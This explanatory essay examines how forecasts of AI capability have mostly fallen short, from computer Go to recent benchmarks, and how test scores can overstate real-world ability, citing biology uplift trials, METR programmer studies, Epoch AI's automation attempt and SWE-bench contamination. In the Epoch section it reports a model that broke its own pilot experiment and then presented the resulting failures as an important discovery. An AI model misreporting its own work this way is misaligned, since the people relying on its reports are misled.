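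Reasoning models are a more recent example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, links their skill at multi-step tasks to large-scale reinforcement learning and to searching for solutions while they answer. The standard scaling law for loss has terms for parameters and training text, but not for these two factors. Testing more of the older models would have made the law's constants more precise, but it would not have added the missing terms. Researchers could fit new laws once several reasoning models existed, but they had no earlier reasoning models from which to predict the first ones.

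To separate the two causes, a developer can train models of several sizes with the old method and again with the new one. Released models rarely allow this comparison because their makers usually change size, data and method together, so a trend across them reflects all three changes. Even a controlled comparison can mislead if it stops at small sizes. If a new method helps a small model as much as doubling its computing power would, but helps a large model as much as a tenfold increase would, the developer will see a modest improvement in small experiments and discover the larger one only after training the large model.

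## How often have forecasts of AI capability been overtaken?

A developer who can't predict from small experiments what the next model will do has to rely partly on judgement. People have made such judgements for decades, and some recorded a date or a probability that anyone can now compare with what happened.

### Computer Go

Go is a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In May 2014, *Wired* magazine published an article on why computers still couldn't beat the best players. The makers of Crazy Stone, the top program at the time, admitted that it had "no chance" against a human champion. They guessed that a win was ten years away, and *Wired* warned that even this might be too optimistic. Less than two years later, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten the European champion 5–0, and Oremus (2016) revisited the *Wired* article in *A Computer Has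 Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*

AlphaGo next played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, who was confident of winning "at least this time". AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in March 2016 (Scientific American, *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*), eight years earlier than Crazy Stone's makers had guessed. DeepMind founder Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came a decade before many experts thought possible.

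One forecaster, writing in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, had expected to wait until 2035 for a Go program as strong as AlphaGo. The forecaster reasoned that expert players can't say how they choose their moves, so programmers couldn't write that knowledge into a program. This was a reasonable argument about hand-written programs, but AlphaGo combined an established search technique with neural networks, which learn from examples, so nobody had to put the experts' intuition into words. The forecaster explained the mistake more simply, saying they hadn't expected Hassabis to take up the problem.

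Unlike later forecasters, Crazy Stone's makers gave no probability with their guess of ten years. They may have thought that two years was nearly impossible, or merely unlikely, so it is hard to judge how wrong they were.

### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. They assigned probabilities to the full range of possible scores and competed for $5,000 on each benchmark.

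| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The outcomes on MATH and MMLU were both far in the tails of the forecasts. The best score on MATH had been 6.9% in 2021, and Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, but a model reached that level three years early. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to a separate group of forecasters with a good record to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%.

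The size of the MATH error depended heavily on the closing date. A single result, published on the day the question closed, raised the record from about 7% to 50%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, but the record would have been far below what AI could do, because the new model already existed. Some forecasts were also narrower than the forecasters wanted, because Hypermind limited how much uncertainty they could express.

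Forecasts for the second year were better. In July 2022, Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023, and the outcomes on MATH and MMLU fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predicted ranges. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU again. Their median MMLU forecast in July was 72.5%, but GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give about 74%.

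Steinhardt had listed ways models might improve, such as greater size and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but the list left out the gains from additional training data, which developers usually use when they train larger models. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that the method works, but they show that forecasters could correct for the first year's errors.

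### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with 169 participants, held between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

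Four of the forecasting questions concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group of forecasters had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
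| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate progress in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI did not reflect poorer forecasting overall.

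Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

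The Institute had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserved the most trust, but it found no link between accuracy on the short-term questions and any particular view of those risks. A developer therefore can't use these results to decide which long-term warnings to believe.

### Virologists and a test they expected to hold until after 2030

In the next case, a mistaken forecast of AI capability also distorted an estimate of risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median forecast was that a language model would not match a top-performing team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that models had already reached this level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting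 biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached the virologists' level. AI had already reached that level by the time the study appeared, so the estimate that applied was 1.5%, five times the lower figure.

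The 1.5% figure is also a forecast, and it concerns an event far harder to predict than a test score. Answering questions about experiments differs from carrying them out, and forecasts of how much AI would help people in a laboratory trial were too high.

### The 2025 survey

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would progress by the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

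| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
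| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but it later revised that score to 72.6%, which doubled the error to about 13 points. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, and the revenue forecast was about half the actual figure.

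Some of the good results may be partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, with a reported score of about 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median after it was about 10% too high. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Other leading models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

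A few dozen respondents explained their answers. For Cybench, some judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, which would suggest that a model was good at attacking computer systems. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that developers were working hard to improve their scores and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was not sure why progress had been slower.

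The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance for model autonomy. Both rose. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, the level at which models would give meaningful help to people with only basic training in a relevant field. That level rose too. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, before the question could be settled.

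The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so their accuracy doesn't show that experts in general had stopped underestimating AI. But they weren't accurate simply because they expected fast progress. Respondents who gave later dates did slightly better on the benchmark questions, though the difference could easily be chance.

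Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. These respondents were reasonably well calibrated about benchmark scores but overconfident about revenue from the same models, perhaps because they had less revenue data to work from.

### Time horizons in 2026

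Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and later joined METR. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon, at 50% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

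Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated the time horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra now expected a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

The retraction replaced one forecast with another, so it is weaker evidence than an outcome. The 12-hour horizon was still below the 24 hours Cotra had predicted. If it had kept growing at the long-run rate for ten more months, it would have reached about 36 hours, within the original range. To reach 100 hours in that time, it would have to double roughly every three months. METR has since moved to newer, harder tasks, so its later results can't show directly which forecast was better.

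Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a similar forecast from that spring. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the length of the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had already passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two.

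### Two Millennium Prize Problems

The same panel had earlier forecast whether AI would solve a famous problem in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

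AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes a team of 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, and a computer-checked proof. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines of code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step using several checking programs.

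Experts thought this event was 60% likely by 2040, so the fact that it has happened doesn't contradict them. The surprise is in the timing, which is easier to judge against the forecasts for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of about 20% for both experts and superforecasters. Under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which can't happen until two years after publication. A proof would have to appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030, which leaves a little over three years from the survey. If the chance was the same each year, a 20% forecast implies about 7% a year. For panellists who didn't know about the two-year rule, the 20% would have covered about five years, or roughly 4% a year.

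The rule also means that a forecast's score may not reflect what the technology achieved. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave a 2% chance for 2027, because a proof would have had to appear before the end of 2025. That forecast will almost certainly count as a success, although AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, largely because Hassabis had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away.

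On Metaculus, 230 people answered the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), and at one point their combined forecast put the chance at 38%.

OpenAI's researchers were surprised too. The company set the model on all six remaining problems on 1 September, a week before the announcement. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Unlike the panel, OpenAI's staff had access to the model, though its training had begun only in late August. They still underestimated what thousands of copies could do together in about 88 hours.

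On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors considered it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. The revision shows that informed people thought their earlier forecasts were too slow, but not that the new ones are right. Revisions can overshoot, and the respondents who raised their FrontierMath forecasts after o3 went slightly too far.

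### How much do several misses prove?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the outcomes on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. One such outcome is not much of an embarrassment, since events with a probability of 10% should happen a tenth of the time. Three together look much worse. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of all three would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 = 0.0013

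or about 0.1%. A forecaster who takes this figure at face value would conclude that the superforecasters' whole view of AI was almost certainly wrong.

But the outcomes were not independent, because the same models took all three benchmarks. In mid-2023, for example, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU and a further-trained version of it held the record on MATH. A forecaster who underestimated GPT-4 would have been wrong about both benchmarks for the same reason.

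A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will progress quickly, in which case each benchmark has an 80% chance of reaching its eventual score. In the other 90% of cases, progress is slow and each has a 4.5% chance. Overall, each outcome has a probability of about 12%, which is also the average of the superforecasters' three figures. The probability of all three is

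0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.045³ = 0.051

or about 5%. That is roughly 30 times what the forecaster would get by multiplying 12% by itself three times. The probability of all three can't exceed the smallest of the separate probabilities, so for the superforecasters the limit is 7.2%. Depending on how closely they thought the benchmarks were linked, the joint result was somewhere between a 1-in-740 surprise and a 1-in-14 surprise.

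The same correction applies when comparing the two groups. The experts' probabilities for the three outcomes multiply to 2.3%, which is 17 times the superforecasters' figure, but on any one benchmark the experts' probability was only two to three and a half times as high. If the three results are close to being one result, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts more on AI, by a factor closer to two to three and a half than to 17.

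Missed forecasts from different periods are better evidence because they are more likely to be separate errors. The developers and method behind AlphaGo, and the people who underestimated it, had little connection to the 2022 MATH result, and the virologists were forecasting something different. Nearly all the surprises since 2022 have come from language models, so a long list of them overstates how many separate errors forecasters have made.

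### Why the forecasts were wrong

Part of the pattern arises because people are more likely to remember forecasts that were overtaken. The guess that Go was ten years away is famous because AlphaGo arrived so soon, and few people write articles about predictions that were roughly right. Contests that fix their questions in advance largely avoid this problem. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* recommends recording forecasts and checking them afterwards for much the same reason.

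Even in such contests, most errors in forecasting AI capabilities were underestimates. The first year of Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey produced 13 forecasts of AI performance. Nine were too low, two were too high and two were about right. MATH and MMLU appear twice in that count, so some of the errors are linked and the count is weaker evidence than it seems. The imbalance is still hard to explain by selective memory alone.

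Some forecasters started from figures that were already out of date. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. A model had reached 50% at about the time they were answering, and many seem not to have accounted for it. In the 2025 survey, the starting figure for revenue was $4.7 billion, calculated using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for December was about $6.4 billion.

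The outdated starting figure accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from the more recent figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the error was growth that respondents didn't expect. Many of them had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it rose almost fivefold.

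Other forecasters had current figures but did not extend the trend. This was one of the problems with the Cybench forecasts, and most participants in the 2022 tournament would have done at least as well by extending the trend as by using their own judgement. Extending the trend also seems to have worked for predicting AI's skill at forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line through models' past scores and estimated that they could match the best human forecasters in about a year. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later reported that they probably had.

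Extrapolating a trend works less well when the trend changes, as it did with revenue. Forecasters also have to choose which past period to extrapolate from. Cotra had noticed that recent progress on time horizons might be faster than the long-run average, but adjusted the forecast by only a few hours.

The largest single errors came from methods that forecasters had not allowed for. AlphaGo's neural networks avoided the problem of extracting knowledge from expert players. The model that reached 50% on MATH had trained on a large amount of mathematical text and worked through problems step by step. When people made their forecasts in 2021, few results on MATH had been published, and most came from models that answered without showing any reasoning. Extrapolating from those results would have given almost no information about what a different approach could do.

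Forecasters can't list methods that don't exist yet, but they can check how often scores have jumped before. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting a passage's last word, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. Scores on MATH started from almost the same level and rose by almost the same amount. Given the LAMBADA precedent and how few attempts had been made at MATH, a forecaster in 2021 had reason to give a score of 50% far more than a negligible chance, even if their best single guess was 13%.

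## Do tests ever make models look more capable than they are?

Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. But when researchers asked how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, the forecasts were far too high. A model can do very well on questions about a kind of work without helping anyone much to do it, so forecasts that predict real results directly from test scores can be too high.

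### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 participants could use the internet but not AI.

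The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus in the cells. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict these figures. The table gives their median forecasts.

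| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the overall forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded. The trial is therefore strong evidence that novices find this work harder than forecasters thought, but much weaker evidence about how much AI helps. The forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which falls within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

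Most of the other measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, though this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

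When the other tasks stay hard, a gain on one task only slightly raises the share of people who complete them all. If AI had raised success at growing cells from 55% to 69% and changed nothing else, the share of people completing all three tasks would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77.

The models caused some of the difficulty. On the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and materials, so although people with AI first requested materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the right ones. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. But the heaviest users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn some laboratory skills better by watching.

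### Novices at a computer

A second study from the same period had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The problems came from eight benchmarks, including the virology test that forecasters had expected to stay too hard for AI until after 2030. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of "4.16×" is larger because it is a ratio of odds.

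On three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. On questions about human pathogens, for example, novices with AI scored 41%, compared with 31% for the experts and 10% for novices without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

The models often scored higher alone than novices using AI did. On a molecular biology test, the models got 49% and the novices with AI got 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which the novices with AI beat every model. That result is less reliable because a few participants found the questions online.

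Both studies can be right, because the computer tasks end with an answer, while laboratory work also requires someone to carry it out by hand and notice when it is wrong. An error that loses one mark on a test can spoil days of work in a laboratory. Novices are likely to miss such errors. In the computer study, those who used AI and said they were 100% sure of an answer averaged about 45%.

The benefit of AI also depends on what other sources people have. On one virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper that described the method. The advantage of AI disappeared, with participants averaging 53% with it and 58% without it. Much of the models' benefit elsewhere probably came from finding the right source.

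### Experienced programmers

The best-known case of AI helping less than expected is a trial METR ran between February and June 2025 with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, even though the programmers believed AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

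That figure is now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original group an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new group 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown.

METR doesn't trust these estimates either. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI on some tasks. Some programmers were running several AI agents at once, so they could no longer tell how long any one task had taken.

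Such choices can hide AI's entire benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, AI saves a sixth of the programmer's time. But if the programmer leaves out the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will find no benefit. The real data suggest a similar pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially.

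### Six models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tried a more direct check in 2026 by giving models the work its staff do and grading the results by the same standard it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case.

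Benchmarks seldom penalise the kinds of mistakes the models made. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow. Both models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

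A model that scores 65% may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so it may be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Someone also has to find and fix each mistake before the work is usable.

Newer models fell short too. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the staff standard. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Epoch is a small organisation with its own house style, though, so another employer might have accepted some of the work.

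### Remembered answers and faulty tests

A benchmark can overstate a model's ability if the problems or their solutions were in the model's training data, which is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming skill, is especially exposed to contamination because its 500 problems are real bugs in public software, and the fixes are public too. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its own fix works.

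OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports probing three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

The same investigation found flaws that make scores too low. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws. Over a third of the 138 had tests that required some detail missing from the description, such as the name of a function, and nearly a fifth had tests for extra features that nobody had asked for, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

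These two errors can give models of different skill the same score. About 82 of the problems are flawed, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling the release notes of a later version of the software. A model that solved 31 flawed problems from memory could miss 31 sound ones and still score 84%.

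The flaws also help explain why the 2025 survey's forecast of 88% for this benchmark was too high. The flaws found in OpenAI's audit alone affect about 16% of the problems, so a model that had never seen the answers would have had great difficulty scoring above 84%. Epoch AI had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at only 5 to 10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

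Even a solution that passes the tests without cheating may be of little use to the software's maintainers. METR published a note in March 2026 on how many passing solutions the maintainers would reject.

### Tidy tasks

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* similarly argues that METR's own tasks are too tidy to reveal much about real jobs. A program must be able to grade them, only the model's actions change the environment, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. In METR's original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

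Tidy tasks also often give quick feedback. A model that writes a program can run it and see an error within seconds. In the Active Site trial, participants waited up to a day to learn whether they had assembled their DNA correctly, and a mistake in growing cells might take longer to show.

Witkin also thinks that METR's human timings are too long, which would inflate every time horizon. METR paid its contractors partly by the hour and gave them unfamiliar tasks. On problems in METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. A task that takes a contractor five hours might then take an engineer who knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour. The contractor's time is a fair comparison if the model would replace a new hire, who also starts without knowing the code, but it overstates the model's ability if the model would replace an engineer who has maintained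 the code for years.

Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the results. If all the human times were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too high but would grow at the same rate. Witkin replies that knowing the code probably saves more time on long tasks, so the true growth may be slower. That is plausible, but nobody has timed enough specialists to show how much slower the growth is.

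Developers can also train a model for the kind of task that a benchmark contains. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI compare this to teaching a student for an exam. This training differs from contamination because the model acquires a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one. Testers can detect memorised answers by writing new questions of the same type, but a model trained for that type of question will do well on the new ones too. To find out whether the skill is narrow, testers would have to give the model a different kind of work, as Epoch did.

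### Do these gaps close?

Studies of real work take so long that the models they test are usually out of date by the time the results are published. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its paper came out in February 2026. The paper warns against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, because newer biology tools make fewer errors with DNA sequences and people are getting better at using AI. After seeing the results, forecasters predicted that a repeat of the trial would find a success rate with AI of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overreacted to one surprising result.

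Programming has changed faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated in July that coding agents had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic. The estimate starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and it assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was then. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even a much smaller gain would be a large change from the 19% slowdown of early 2025, although the two figures come from different people doing different work.

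One of the gaps Epoch found has closed. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

But the models' age can't explain Epoch's November result, since the models that failed included the two at the top of its index. Better models also don't repair faulty tests or remove old solutions from training data. The gaps between test scores and practical ability that do close will do so at different times, probably later for physical work and for work that nobody can check quickly. METR's recent tests suggest that models are also improving on work that is hard to score. A developer who takes a high benchmark score as a sign of danger may therefore be early rather than wrong, though these studies give little indication of by how much.

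### Too low and too high at once

A score can understate how well a model could do on the test's own tasks (the elicitation gap) and still overstate the model's ability when people treat the score as a measure of something else, such as what a novice could achieve with the model's help.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models' test score probably overstated what novices could do with them and understated what skilled users could do. The models scored 49% on the molecular biology test, about twice what novices achieved with AI. But the testers used a simple prompt with no worked examples, so a skilled user who added tools and made repeated attempts might have got more than 49% from the same models. Similarly, scores in Epoch's version of SWE-bench Verified rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch improved the scaffold and raised the token limits. The old scaffold and limits had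 made the earlier scores too low, even if remembered solutions had raised some of them.

Testers can't assume that the errors that raise a score cancel out the errors that lower it. Suppose two models each score 40%. The first got 10 of those points from memorized answers and would gain 15 with a better scaffold, so its real level is 45%. The second got 20 points from memorized answers and would gain only 5 with a better scaffold, so its real level is 25%.

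Which error matters more depends on the danger. If a developer is worried about beginners in a laboratory, a high score on biology questions probably overstates the immediate risk. For a skilled team attacking computer networks, a score from short runs with a basic scaffold is more likely to be too low. The evidence from novices is least reassuring about a model that acts alone in software, because no person has to carry out its answers.

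## How far can a trend in test scores be extended?

A developer who knows whether a score is too high or too low still has to estimate what next year's models will do. The obvious method is to plot past scores against release dates and extend the line. This works only briefly with a single benchmark, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the top. Researchers have therefore looked for scales that can measure both weak and strong models. One combines many benchmarks into a single ability value, and another is METR's time horizon.

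### One ability value from many benchmarks

A latent capability is a single hidden ability value inferred from a model's scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that every score follows an S-shaped curve:

Score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

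The formula lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and the older one has a difficulty of 1.

| | Score on older benchmark | Score on newer benchmark | Inferred ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | not tested | 1 |
| Model Y | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Model Z | not tested | 50% | 3 |

Model X scores 50% on the older benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 1. Model Y scores 88% on the older benchmark, so its ability is one unit higher, at 2. Y scores 12% on the newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above Y's ability, at 3. Model Z scores 50% on the newer benchmark, so its ability is also 3. The formula predicts that Z would score 98% on the older benchmark.

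The comparison between X and Z depends entirely on Y. If Y had scored 5% on the newer benchmark instead of 12%, the benchmark's inferred difficulty and Z's inferred ability would both be about 3.5. Small differences in scores near the bottom of the curve have large effects on these estimates, and the newest benchmarks have mostly low scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

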